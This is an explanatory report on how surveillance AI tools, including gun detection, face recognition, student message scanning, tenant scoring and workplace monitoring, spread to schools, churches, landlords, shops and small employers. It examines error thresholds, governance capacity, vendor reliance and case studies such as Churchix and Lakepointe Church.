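# Surveillance AI in Small Institutions: Schools, Churches, Landlords, Shops and Small Employers

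## The monitoring tools and the institutions that use them

Surveillance AI is software that uses machine learning to monitor people, their messages or their records, and to produce alerts or scores about them. Police forces, armed forces, airports and large companies bought it first. Schools, churches, landlords, shops and small employers now use similar products, and many have no employee whose job is to check the results. In this report, a monitoring tool is any such product, and a vendor is the company that sells it.

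"Small" refers to specialist staff and skill more than to headcount. A school district with ten thousand pupils is small if it has few or no people working on law, privacy or security, while a law office with twenty employees may not be. Small institutions tend to be short of governance capacity, meaning the ability to choose a tool, set it up, check its results, limit its use and answer for its harms.

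### Four kinds of tool

Software that detects weapons and behaviour runs on a building's existing video cameras. It labels each object in a video frame (a dog, a human, a possible gun) and sends on the frames that seem to contain a gun, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The main suppliers are Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI, which also sells detection of fights and medical emergencies. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) gives a price of $385 per camera stream per year for one Texas district and $500 for Omnilert before discounts, so a school with forty cameras would pay between $15,000 and $20,000 a year. Entrance scanners require new hardware. Evolv sells one that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to judge the material, size and shape of things in bags or under clothing, so unlike camera software, it can find a hidden gun.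 Some schools have also installed bathroom microphones that react to gunshots or calls for help, as *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes.

Face recognition identifies people, and number-plate readers identify cars. The EU's AI Act describes biometric identification as the automated comparison of a person's features with those of people in a database (European Commission, *Article 3*). In a shop, that database is a watchlist of faces that staff want to know about. According to NIST, the US standards institute, most search algorithms score the new face against every stored face, sort the scores and return those above a cut-off. A longer watchlist therefore gives each passer-by more chances of a wrong match. Plate readers take still images, from which software extracts the plate number and often the make, model and colour of the car.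 Ramsey's *Installing License Plate Readers in HOAs* says that police and repossession firms used plate readers before homeowners' associations, the private bodies that run many American housing developments, began to install them. *How to Pump the Brakes*, a guide from the American Civil Liberties Union, says that private owners of cameras from the vendor Flock Safety can draw up their own "hot lists" of plates.

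A third type of product scans messages, documents and browsing. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell this service to American schools. Some scan emails and documents on school accounts, some scan web searches and the sites pupils visit, and some scan social media. Unlike an ordinary web filter, which only blocks pages, these products link flagged words to a named pupil and pass them to staff. Twelve of the 14 offer monitoring at any hour and in any place outside school. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay the vendor Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, which Fortune (2025) compares to the cost of one extra counsellor.

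Buyers cannot always tell from a vendor's description what a product monitors. One answer in Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* lists web browsers among the things the company does not monitor, but another lists activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome among the things it does.

Scoring tools combine records about a person into a number or a recommendation. Tenant-screening reports draw on eviction filings, criminal records and credit history, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* notes that some landlords receive only the score or recommendation. Four of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied give pupils "wellness" or "risk" scores. In one Florida district, the schools shared grades and attendance with the local police, and an algorithm used them to produce a list of "potential future criminals". Protests led the school board to end the arrangement.

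Tools that track work activity, nicknamed "bossware", belong with scoring tools because keystroke data is of little use to a manager until software turns it into a productivity figure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sorts them by workplace. Offices use screenshots and keyboard and mouse logging, vehicles have app-based tracking and speed and braking monitors, and warehouses use scanners and wearable devices. "Any employer of any size" can start using them, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

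### From sensor to action

All of these tools follow the same sequence of sensor, model, score, threshold, alert, human review and action. For example, a hypothetical secondary school might have forty cameras and gun-detection software.

On a wet afternoon, a camera above a school's bus bay records a boy pulling a folded black umbrella from his coat. The camera is the sensor. The model, a program that learned from many thousands of labelled images, gives the object in his hand a score of 0.83 for "handgun" on a scale from 0 to 1. The vendor set the threshold at 0.80 at installation, and nobody at the school has changed it since. The score is above the threshold, so the software sends an alert with a still picture, a red box around the boy's hand and the name of the camera. A reviewer has a few seconds to confirm or cancel it. The picture is blurred, the object is dark and has a handle, and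 the reviewer confirms. The last step is the action, in which the deputy head locks the doors and the police send a car.

The score of 0.83 is the model's output. It means that guns turn up in 83 of every 100 such pictures only if the vendor has adjusted it against real outcomes from places like this one.

In other tools, the sensor may be a school email account or a credit file, and the action a call to a parent or a refusal to let a flat. Human review varies most. VOLT AI's own employees check its alerts, while Omnilert lets schools choose between its reviewers and their own. Gaggle says two reviewers check a concern in turn, and the school then gets an email if it can wait or a phone call if it cannot. O'Daffer and colleagues found human review at only six of the 14 companies, but they relied on company websites and listed Gaggle as having none, so the true number is probably higher.

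An alert can also go to more than one group of people. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the system in a large Maryland district. Safety staff validate or cancel each Omnilert alert and notify the police only of those they validate. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", so they see an alarming picture on their phones but have no assigned task.

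### Moving the threshold

Suppose the invented school tests its cameras for a week. A trainer carries five replica pistols past them, one at a time, and the software also scores 2,000 harmless objects in people's hands. Three possible thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Harmless objects that set off an alert | False alarm rate | Replicas missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 of 2,000 | 6% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
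| 0.80 | 30 of 2,000 | 1.5% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 3 of 2,000 | 0.15% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that set off an alert, and the miss rate is the share of real threats that set off none. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, also depends on how common guns are among everything the cameras see. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, and reducing both requires a better model or a clearer picture. At a threshold of 0.95, the boy's umbrella sets off no alert, but neither do three of the five replicas.

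No threshold is right for every use. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, warns against the intuitive choice of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other or when the thing sought is rare. Testers often decide what rate of false alarms they will accept, then set the threshold to match. In its tests of face recognition, NIST (2019) used the threshold at which an algorithm wrongly matched 3 in every 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people.

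Users may strongly resist a change to this setting, as British police did. The police search images of suspects against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month, as Wilding and Boffey reported from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

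Those two percentages do not separate good leads from bad ones, so they cannot settle whether the council was right to go back. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. That figure does not count the wrong faces returned as well, so it cannot settle the question either. The Home Office relies on trained operators to reject wrong faces, and it has bought a replacement algorithm.

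### The parties and their power

The deployer is the institution that uses a tool on people. The AI Act also uses this term, but it calls the vendor the "provider". Some vendors build their tools on a general AI model trained by another company, the developer. A firm that sells a message scanner built on another company's language model depends on that developer's terms and choices, while a firm that trains its own gun detector does not depend on a developer.

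The people watched are pupils, tenants, workers, customers or church members, who usually had no part in the decision to buy the tool. The police may eventually become involved, and how that happens depends on the product. Gaggle says it asks the authorities to check on a child only if the child's life seems to be in imminent danger and three attempts to reach the school's contacts have failed. Flock Safety lets private customers decide whether their plate readers send alerts to police.

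Written procedures do not always keep the parties apart. In October 2025, Omnilert mistook a bag of crisps for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Fifteen people received the alert, and ten of them worked for the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. Four pupils whom officers handcuffed have since sued the school system, the school board, the principal, the school safety officer, the police department and Omnilert, as Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

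Institutions that deploy these tools rarely have power like that of the state, which can arrest, fine and imprison people but must usually justify doing so to a court. A school can suspend a pupil or write something into a record that follows the child for years. An employer controls wages and shifts, a landlord controls the home, and a shop can bar a customer who has no other supermarket within walking distance. A church has no formal hold over anyone, but a member who loses its trust may also lose most of their friends. American public schools are government bodies, so constitutional limits on searches apply to them, though less strictly than to the police. Those limits mostly don't apply to private landlords and shops.

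These institutions can all do serious harm with little procedure. Fortune (2024) reports that Mary Louis, an American with a housing voucher, applied for a flat and offered references to show sixteen years of rent paid early or on time. The management company, which had used a screening service called SafeRent, replied that it accepted no appeals and could not override the result. A police force could not lawfully close a case that way. Schools and shops have no power of arrest, but an alert they send to the police can lead to one.

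### The argument for control at the source

People who worry about this spread often conclude that the companies supplying the technology should carry the main responsibility for controlling it. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Monitoring tools spread to institutions that did not shape them. Vendors, often with larger or different customers in mind, decided what the tools detect and how sensitive they are.
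2. The tools' errors in these institutions are frequent, or costly when they occur.
3. These institutions cannot catch the errors or restrain misuse, including change of purpose, the use of a tool for something other than the reason given for installing it.
4. Legal duties on these institutions are hard to enforce, because there are so many of them and each is small.
5. Control must therefore sit upstream, in limits that the vendor or developer sets and the deployer cannot remove.

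The argument depends heavily on the word "cannot" in step 3. If a day's training, or one privacy officer shared among ten school districts, would let these institutions catch most errors, the case for moving control elsewhere is much weaker. Step 2 may be true of one kind of tool but not another, since a wrong gun alert and a wrong productivity score cause different harm.

Step 5 works only if vendors and developers can see or limit what their customers do and have a reason to, whether from law, liability or reputation. The other four steps do not provide these conditions. A vendor that earns more when customers find more uses for its cameras has a reason not to monitor or limit those uses. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, immediately gives up most of its control over the model.

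## Governance capacity: what it takes to run a monitoring tool

The claim that small institutions cannot check monitoring tools concerns their governance capacity, which is the ability to choose, set up, check and limit a tool and to answer for its use. Each of these five tasks takes staff time and a different skill, so an institution may do one well and have nobody to do another.

### What each ability takes

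Before paying for a monitoring tool, an institution has to find out what it does and decide whether to buy one at all. American universities often send vendors a standard questionnaire of 300 questions about security and risk. At two minutes an answer, reading one completed form takes ten hours, and comparing three vendors takes most of a working week. Reading the answers does not verify them. In *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), an interview study of staff at seven universities, one participant says of vendors that "if they're going to lie to you, you have no way to detect". Another says the security team lacks the staff to check every statement. Some purchases skip the questionnaire because departments buy $40-a-month applications without telling the purchasing office.

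British employers must by law complete a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to workers, before monitoring staff emails or messages. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains this duty in *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*. Employers must also tell workers the purpose of the monitoring, and would struggle to justify reading messages if measuring network traffic would be enough.

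Setting up a monitoring tool means choosing the alert threshold, deciding who receives alerts and what they do next, and agreeing with the vendor on who owns the data and how long to keep it. This takes someone who understands the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, and someone who knows the building. In the hypothetical school with forty cameras, nobody had changed the vendor's threshold of 0.80 since installation.

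Checking alerts takes time every week. That school's cameras produced 30 false alerts in their test week at 0.80. If a staff member spends five minutes investigating each one and recording the outcome, that takes two and a half hours a week, or 90 hours over a 36-week school year. The school can use the log to calculate the tool's precision, but not how many guns it misses, because a missed gun sets off no alert.

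The school has to test the cameras to estimate how many guns they miss, and small tests can mislead. At a threshold of 0.50 the software caught all five replica pistols, but a tool that misses 45% of guns would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the trainer would have to carry a replica past the cameras 59 times without a miss. Someone at the school has to know this, and also that a result from the bus bay on a bright morning may not hold for a dark corridor.

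Limiting a tool means deciding what staff may not use it for, who may see its records and when to delete them, and making colleagues comply. Record-keeping alone can take much of someone's time. In the ICO's *Data processing activities*, a survey of organisations that hold personal data, the person responsible for data at a non-profit theatre spent 50–60% of their time keeping records up to date and deleting old ones, though the theatre held little more than names, addresses and emails from its box office. Making colleagues comply also takes authority, which technical staff often lack.

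Answering for harm means telling people what happened to them, hearing their appeals, correcting their records and paying for damage. It also requires someone with the power to overturn a result. The company that refused Mary Louis a flat said it could not override SafeRent's score, so it lacked that power whatever its budget. An institution also has to answer for the data it stores, as the school district in Vancouver, Washington, had to after exposing pupils' files.

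A contract can take away some of these abilities even when an institution has the staff for them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a publicly funded college in Ontario that uses software to predict which students will drop out. The college's data scientists could not manually adjust the algorithm that the vendor's platform selected, so, like most buyers, the college could work mainly on the scores it produced. The researchers built a research version of such a system from 168,550 student records and tried six ways of making its output fairer between groups without changing the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another and did not consistently reduce the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because they used a group's size as the sign of disadvantage. The study covered one college and simulated the contract,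 but it shows that fairness figures can improve while the same students go without help.

### Size, money and good intentions

School staff who handle privacy mostly care about it, but their employers often leave it out of their job descriptions. CoSN, an association of American school technology leaders, surveyed 401 of them between June and September 2024 for its *2025 National Student Data Privacy Report*. Protecting pupils' data was one of the top two priorities for 88%. Among those responsible for their district's privacy programme, 73% said their job description did not mention privacy, and 17% had received no privacy training. (The last two figures are from the report's summary; its detailed findings give 78% and 16%.)

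Respondents answered less positively as the questions became more specific. While 77% said their district had a process for vetting the privacy and security of new technology, only 55% said that teachers knew about it and used it. Similarly, 67% said their leaders had ensured adequate policies, but only 48% had policies covering how long to keep records, how to protect them and who may see them. Only 43% regularly audited their privacy and security practices. The districts were assessing themselves, so actual practice may be worse, and the questions concerned pupil data in general rather than monitoring tools.

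A district may be able to afford a monitoring tool but not the staff to run it. In the same survey, 60% of respondents named time and 60% named manpower as barriers to improvement, while 36% named money. Time and manpower also cost money, but a software budget does not supply them. More than half of technology leaders in districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils earn under $100,000 a year, according to CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). At the prices Igbonoba reports, a privacy specialist on an $80,000 salary would cost at least four times as much as gun-detection software for forty cameras.

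Size helps, because large districts have more specialists. In the 2026 survey, 78% of very small districts had one to three technology staff, while 64% of those with 25,000 to 150,000 pupils had 50 or more. In the 2025 survey, districts with at least 50,000 pupils were more likely than smaller ones to be in the best-performing group. The difference was statistically significant, but only 13 such districts took part. A large staff does not guarantee good checking, as in Baltimore County, where safety staff review every gun alert but officers still handcuffed pupils over a bag of crisps.

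### Rules on paper

CoSN's 2026 survey drew 607 responses between January and March. The share of districts with guidelines on AI rose from 57% to 79% in a year, which seems to show governance catching up. Over the same year, the share using AI with their cameras rose from 26% to 41%. AI tools that monitor pupils' safety, which CoSN had not asked about before, are used by 38% of districts, including some that use AI with their cameras. One of the survey's partners, Lightspeed Systems, sells such tools.

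However, CoSN asked about generative AI, which produces text and images, so the guidelines mostly concern that rather than monitoring. The most common change was to the acceptable use policy (56% of districts), followed by rules on academic integrity (46%). Only 34% had updated their rules on data privacy. A district can be among the 79% because it tells pupils when they may use a chatbot for an essay, yet have no rule about who may look through camera alerts. Many districts (65%) also said they had too few cybersecurity staff, but the figures do not show whether these are the districts buying cameras.

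Written rules also have to reach the staff who must follow them. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 375 American educators in late 2024 about software they used without their institution's approval. Among the 251 who taught in schools, 31.9% knew of any policy on such software (the paper's abstract gives 30.3%), compared with 24.8% of those at colleges and universities. Twenty-two people admitted breaking a policy they knew about. Institutions had warned 107 educators about the risks, and 33 of them changed what they did.

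The survey included only people who used unapproved software, so it cannot show how common such use is. It left out teachers who know the rules and obey them, so awareness of the rules may be higher among teachers as a whole. Most of the software was for teaching, such as quiz games and design programs. But 31 of the school teachers listed ClassDojo, which lets teachers record pupils' behaviour, so some classroom monitoring probably begins without any institutional decision.

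These educators scored an average of 4.57 out of 5 on questions about how much they valued other people's privacy, yet only 24 of the 375 mentioned privacy or security as a reason for choosing an app. All 62 who distrusted an app kept using it, often because they had no alternative or had built their work around it. An earlier version of the study, *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (Kelso, Soshitaishvili and colleagues, 2025), found that over 40% misunderstood basic terms such as "data broker".

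Of the 21 administrators whom Kelso and colleagues surveyed, three said their institution prohibited unapproved software and thirteen said it decided case by case. Seven had recommended such software themselves. Only two of the 21 worked in schools, so this evidence is mostly about universities. One administrator wrote that "This isn't an IT issue so much as it is a governance issue", meaning that leaders had not said who could approve a tool or grant exceptions. CoSN found the same gap in school districts, where technology leaders typically have no authority over staff outside their own department. The head of the institution could close this gap by deciding who has that authority, but hiring more technicians would not.

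### Employers, landlords and churches

Evidence on other small institutions is thinner. The British government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covers 4,450 businesses surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those with ten or more employees, 98% held personal data about their staff. Of the businesses using AI, 17% had no policy on it, and formal written policies were more common at large firms, where 56% had one. The survey also found that 53% knew of regulators' guidance and 19% found it clear. As in schools, a policy on AI may not cover monitoring people.

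The ICO found that 76% of organisations had at most one full-time employee responsible for data protection. Many respondents were sole traders, for whom one person is the whole workforce, and almost half of all respondents held data on fewer than 100 people, so the figure is not clear evidence of a severe shortage. Some sole traders also gave impossible answers, reporting between two and nine employees on the task. The ICO left these answers in and says it will try to improve consistency in the next survey.

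For landlords, the best evidence comes from American public housing. GAO's *Rental Property Technology* reports that all ten public housing agencies its auditors asked wanted more direction on face recognition. Guidance from the federal housing department, HUD, lacks specific direction on managing privacy risks or sharing data with the police. More than 3,300 agencies depend on that guidance, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy risks in using facial recognition in rental housing*. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that HUD told the auditors it had no plans to add to the guidance because agencies must have autonomy in choosing the technology. That autonomy is of limited use to agencies that want more direction on how to exercise it.

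None of these surveys gives separate figures for private landlords or churches, and comparable figures are hard to find elsewhere. The view that they lack capacity is an inference from their size and from the limited capacity of schools, which have more staff and more legal requirements to meet. The inference is reasonable for a landlord with six flats but weak for a company that manages thousands.

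### Three hard cases

Suppose a national retail chain installs face recognition in 500 shops. Head office has lawyers, a purchasing department and a security team, so it can choose the system, set it up and answer a lawsuit. But a match appears on the phone of a shop assistant who has had no training, does not know how often matches are wrong and has a few seconds to decide whether to confront a customer. The chain therefore has little capacity to check matches at the point where checking would protect anyone. American regulators alleged roughly this about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. A chain like this could train its staff next month if it wanted to, so a law requiring training could work.

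A church with forty members might have a volunteer looking after its door camera. Its denomination's lawyers can vet a contract, write a policy on keeping footage and respond to a complaint, but they cannot tell on a Sunday morning whether a man the system flags is the person on the watchlist or his brother. In some denominations each congregation governs itself, so the lawyers can only advise. The church therefore has much of the help it needs to choose a tool and answer complaints, but very little help with checking the tool's results or limiting its use.

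A small institution could also decide not to use face recognition, which takes little capacity. The ICO's *Employee monitoring*, a short guide for small businesses and clubs, starts with the reasons for monitoring and whether it is right for the organisation at all. People who argue for upstream control tend to assume that the institution already has the tool. A denomination with two lawyers could protect hundreds of congregations with one page advising them not to buy face recognition.

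The hardest case is a school with 200 pupils whose vendor employs people to review every gun alert before passing it on. Those reviewers look at alerts all day and are probably better than a deputy head at telling a pistol from an umbrella in a blurred picture. With their help, the school has more capacity to judge single alerts than many large districts. But it sees only the alerts that the reviewers confirm. Unless the contract says otherwise, it does not learn how many they cancelled, so it cannot work out the software's false alarm rate. It also has no information about misses. The reviewers lack local knowledge, such as that the drama club is rehearsing with a prop rifle. If an alert leads to a pupil being handcuffed, the parents will complain to the head teacher.

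### Borrowed capacity

The school's arrangement points to the main objection to this argument, which is that a small institution need not govern a monitoring tool alone, just as it doesn't make its own boilers or audit its own accounts. It can get help from a vendor, a parent body or a consortium, as many already do in other fields. Of the districts in the 2026 CoSN survey that had suffered a cyberattack, 56% had help from their insurance company and 45% worked with state or federal partners.

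Parent bodies can share expertise with little effort. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* describes a university that uses five mandatory questions supplied by its state government, two of them on security and one on accessibility. A vendor that answers no to any of them does not get a contract. Experts have already made the difficult judgement, so the university only has to apply it. Many school districts would welcome something similar. On pupils' safety when using AI tools, 55% of CoSN's respondents wanted non-binding guidance from their state and 24% wanted a list of approved options. Few wanted mandates, partly for fear that the state would not pay for them.

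The five questions still rely on the vendor's own answers, as do most larger schemes. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors to complete a 23-question form about their AI systems and keeps a registry of the forms. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Others gave figures such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the data behind them. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each member to judge the answers.

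The forms covered many kinds of public-sector software, not monitoring tools in particular, and were somewhat useful for starting a conversation. An official who reads that a vendor relies on "human review" can ask who the reviewers are and what they see. But asking takes time and some technical knowledge, which a small institution may lack. Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors often treated the form as marketing, since the registry displays their products to member governments.

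Relying on the vendor to review alerts creates a conflict of interest. A company that reviews its own alerts has a reason to do it well, because missed guns and wrongful arrests bring lawsuits and lose customers, but its interests still differ from the school's. Cancelling an alert about a real gun could ruin the company, while passing on a doubtful picture does it little harm, so reviewers have a reason to let doubtful pictures through. The company also supplies the figures the school uses to judge it when the contract comes up for renewal. A vendor can sensibly review single alerts, but someone whose income does not depend on the result has to check how well it does so.

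That person could be a privacy specialist shared by ten districts, at about $8,000 a year each on the salary assumed above. A consortium could run the 59 passes with a replica pistol once per product, publish the results, and write a duty to report cancelled alerts into every member's contract. Each school would then need much less statistical skill, which is the scarcest part of checking. It would still need someone who knows its cameras, lighting and pupils and has the authority to tell a colleague to stop misusing the system. An existing employee can do this if the head gives them the job and the hours for it.

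## How the tools spread

A monitoring tool can spread in at least three ways. The product spreads when another institution installs it. Data spreads when one institution sends its records to another, as when schools in a Florida district gave pupils' grades to the local police. Access spreads when outsiders get permission to search a system or receive its alerts while the records stay where they are, as when a landlord lets detectives search footage from a lobby camera.

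The distinction matters most when an institution changes its mind. It can cancel the contract to stop using a product, and it can usually withdraw access by changing a setting, if someone on the staff knows the setting exists. It cannot recall records that another body has copied. Surveys and vendors' figures mostly count products, so they show little about who can see the results.

### Churches that asked for face recognition

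Face-Six, a small Israeli company, marketed face recognition to casinos and police forces, according to Motherboard. Its chief executive, Moshe Greenshpan, told ChurchMag, a website about technology for churches, that he had not known of any church market until ten churches in different countries asked him, within a short time, for software that could recognise members at events. The company made them a product called Churchix.

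That account comes only from Greenshpan, and it helps him as a seller whom critics accuse of bringing surveillance into churches. Some pastors did want the product, though. In the comments below the ChurchMag interview, the pastor of a church of about 700 people wrote that he would install face recognition as soon as the price fell. He thought it could help greeters welcome families by name, help staff notice when a recovering addict or a victim of domestic violence had missed several weeks, and warn security about anyone under a restraining order. Another pastor, who had 45 to 50 people on a Sunday, replied that he already knew all the regulars by name. These are only two comments, but they suggest that demand begins once a church is too large for its pastor to recognise everyone.

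A church that installs Churchix enrols its members by loading a photograph of each one into a database on its own computer. The software extracts facial features from the photographs and compares them with those of the faces it finds in live camera footage or uploaded video. Matches appear on a screen as people arrive, and a volunteer can correct wrong ones. The church then has a record of which events each named person attended and who has stopped coming.

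Greenshpan told ChurchMag that accuracy reaches 99% in a controlled environment, but that real-life conditions are not controlled. Good results require clear enrolment photographs, good lighting and people who face the camera. Even at 99%, a church with 1,000 worshippers would record about ten people wrongly every Sunday. Those errors hardly matter for a head count, but they matter more if a pastor phones the people the software marked absent.

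The same software can run a watchlist. Greenshpan told Deseret News (2019) that a volunteer can click on a stranger's face in a recording, label it "Suspect #1" and receive an alert whenever that person returns. One church enrolled photographs of criminals and sex offenders from its neighbourhood, and Greenshpan told Motherboard that the software identified two of them. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in the same article that the software could falsely identify people as sex offenders, because most face recognition worked badly in uncontrolled lighting and at odd angles.

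Greenshpan argues that Churchix only makes an old practice more efficient. Churches already track attendance by hand, and many publish directories with members' photographs. But a directory shows who belongs to a church, while Churchix also records when each person came. His better argument is that he encourages churches to put the camera at a registration desk, where members choose to look into it, perhaps for a small incentive. This would address most of the privacy objection. The software would also work best there, since people would stand still in good light and face the camera.

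Churches have mostly not taken his advice to be open about the system. In 2015 he told Motherboard that he had not had great success in persuading them to make it visible, and that most wanted to keep it confidential. In August 2025 he told MIT Technology Review that he knew of no church that tells its congregants about the software. Some churches may tell them without informing the vendor, but he had been recommending openness for a decade and had good reason to mention any example he knew of.

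Russell Moore, then head of the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, told Deseret News that members might check on one another less if they knew a computer was doing it, and that some might stop coming. He acknowledged that he might be overreacting, but he preferred congregations whose members know each other well enough to notice an absence. That approach works better in a church of 50 people than in one of 700.

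A few churches use facial recognition for more than tracking attendance. The Restart Project Evangelical Church in Brazil also uses it to judge people's moods from their facial expressions, according to ChurchLeaders' *Facial Recognition in Church?*, which cites Christianity Today.

Churchix stores its database on the church's own computer. This helps protect members' privacy by keeping their faces from the vendor, Face-Six. But it also means that Face-Six probably learns how a church uses the software only if the church tells it, which would make it hard for the company to enforce limits on use.

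### A denomination's agreement

A parent body can bring a product to hundreds of institutions with one agreement. In July 2023 the African Methodist Episcopal Zion Church, a historically Black American denomination, formed a partnership with Gloo, a Colorado company that sells software and marketing services to Christian organisations (Gloo 2023). In December 2024 the denomination adopted a common set of measures for all 1,600 of its US churches, according to Gloo's *A.M.E. Zion Standardizes Common Metrics for Its U.S. Churches* (2024).

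The measures come from a survey that a church invites its members to take through Gloo's texting tools and online forms. Each member receives a personal report on seven dimensions of "flourishing": spirituality, relationships, purpose, finances, health, character and contentment. Members can choose whether to share their results with the church, with or without their name. Church leaders see a report on the whole congregation that also rates the church itself on 15 dimensions. The denomination expects the information to help its district and regional conferences support each church, so data as well as the product may move upwards.

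This is much milder than a hidden camera. Nobody appears in the results without answering questions, and Gloo's main defence is that each member decides what to share, a safeguard that members can see and use. The safeguard is weaker in a small congregation. If twelve people answer and one reports serious money trouble, a pastor who knows all twelve can probably guess who it is. A request from one's own pastor is also harder to ignore than one from a company.

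The figure of 1,600 covers every church in the denomination, whether or not it ran the survey. Eleazar Merriweather, who directs the denomination's church growth department, said the department was "encouraging" every church to take part. The department planned to promote the free kit at its conferences during 2025.

Gloo's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in June, describes products other than surveys, including tools that send members personalised texts and emails, as well as a chat assistant trained on a church's own material. Gloo also offers to combine an organisation's internal records, content and marketing data in one store that AI applications can use. Its subsidiaries include Barna, the research firm behind the survey, and companies that run donor campaigns. A denomination with a lawyer should therefore ask for a written promise that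 survey answers about members' health and finances will never reach Gloo's fundraising businesses.

In the filing, Gloo says its approach protects theological integrity and strengthens personal ministry, claims that are hard for an outsider to check. Gloo builds on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under their standard terms, so those developers' rules bind the company and may also apply to congregations that have never read them.

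Such an agreement gives small churches some of the capacity they lack, since the denomination can negotiate once for all of them. But the denomination is not a neutral adviser, because it wants to know how its churches are doing and benefits when members share more. Its leaders may well negotiate a good price but give less thought to how much a member of a small-town congregation would want the regional office to know.

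### New software on old cameras

Many schools and churches already have cameras, so vendors can sell them surveillance AI without installing much hardware. In *Trusted School Security Cameras*, the San Francisco company Coram advertises weapon detection and alerts about persons of interest "with the cameras you already have". Its system works with any IP camera (one that sends video over a computer network). The Next Web's *Coram raises $35M to turn security cameras into autonomous AI investigators* reports that the software can search months of footage from hundreds of cameras in minutes.

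People may not notice when a camera gets new software. A parent who accepted a recording camera in a school corridor ten years ago sees the same plastic dome today, but the software behind it may now look for particular faces. The purchase can also escape attention inside the institution, because a yearly subscription may fit into the technology budget, while new wiring in every building would probably go to a governing board for approval.

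Lakepointe Church, which has several campuses around Dallas and tens of thousands of worshippers each weekend, bought surveillance software from Coram. According to Coram's account of the sale, the church's old cameras had gaps, and footage was sometimes missing when staff needed it. The new software detects weapons, reads number plates in the car parks and lets staff search video by typing a plain description. Security, IT staff and church leaders use it daily. Coram presents the system as a success, and better footage after a theft or an assault is a real benefit.

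A public dispute over the church's cameras began in September 2026. *How much privacy should you expect at church?* (Pidcock, 2026) reports claims by a YouTube channel, The Religion Business, which relied on unnamed insiders. The channel said that the main campus alone had more than 400 AI cameras, and that leaders had cameras installed in most staff offices for "accountability". Mary Kuti, a former worship pastor, also wrote that cameras in a music studio were hidden in black rafters, and that women had changed clothes there without knowing about them. The senior pastor, Josh Howerton, answered that people felt safer, and that critics could not complain both that predators go undetected in churches and that churches have extensive surveillance. *A Texas megachurch's 400 AI-powered surveillance cameras are deeply disturbing* (Mehta, 2026), a critical commentary, notes that Howerton confirmed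 the church has many cameras but not how many.

Howerton's reply is a fair answer about the children's areas, but it does not explain cameras in staff offices, if the insiders are right about them. Lakepointe has a chief technology officer and a director of IT, so its technical staff is not small and can run the system. The open questions are who may look at the footage and who can overrule the leaders.

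Coram's page for schools also features praise from the church's director of IT. Sociologists who study organisations have long argued that institutions copy their peers when they cannot judge a product themselves, and a testimonial from a large church relies on that habit. A school superintendent who reads that a security team is happy with the software learns nothing about its false alarms. The page is evidence of how Coram sells the product, but not that any school bought it because a church had.

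Two suppliers of gun detection have military roots. Former US Navy SEALs founded ZeroEyes, and Omnilert traces its detection software to American defence work on target recognition. These backgrounds help with sales and may well help with the work, since someone who has handled many guns should be better at recognising one in a blurred picture. But neither simply passed a military system on to schools. ZeroEyes started after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and Omnilert was already selling emergency messages to colleges before it added gun detection.

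### Grants and mandates

Outside funding makes it easier for small institutions to buy surveillance tools. Motorola Solutions, which sells video security to many kinds of customer, offers help with applications for government grants and links to that help from its *Church security plan*, a page of advice for places of worship. A church that would never have written a grant application can get the idea, help with the application and the product from the same company. The company has no reason to suggest spending the money on a better lock or a part-time safeguarding officer.

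Grant rules can also slow a technology's spread. HUD, the federal housing department, does not let public housing agencies spend money from one of its safety grants on face recognition.

By late March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). Georgia's House of Representatives had passed that state's bill, while the bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote in either chamber. A Tennessee legislator had instead proposed grants for districts that wanted to try the systems.

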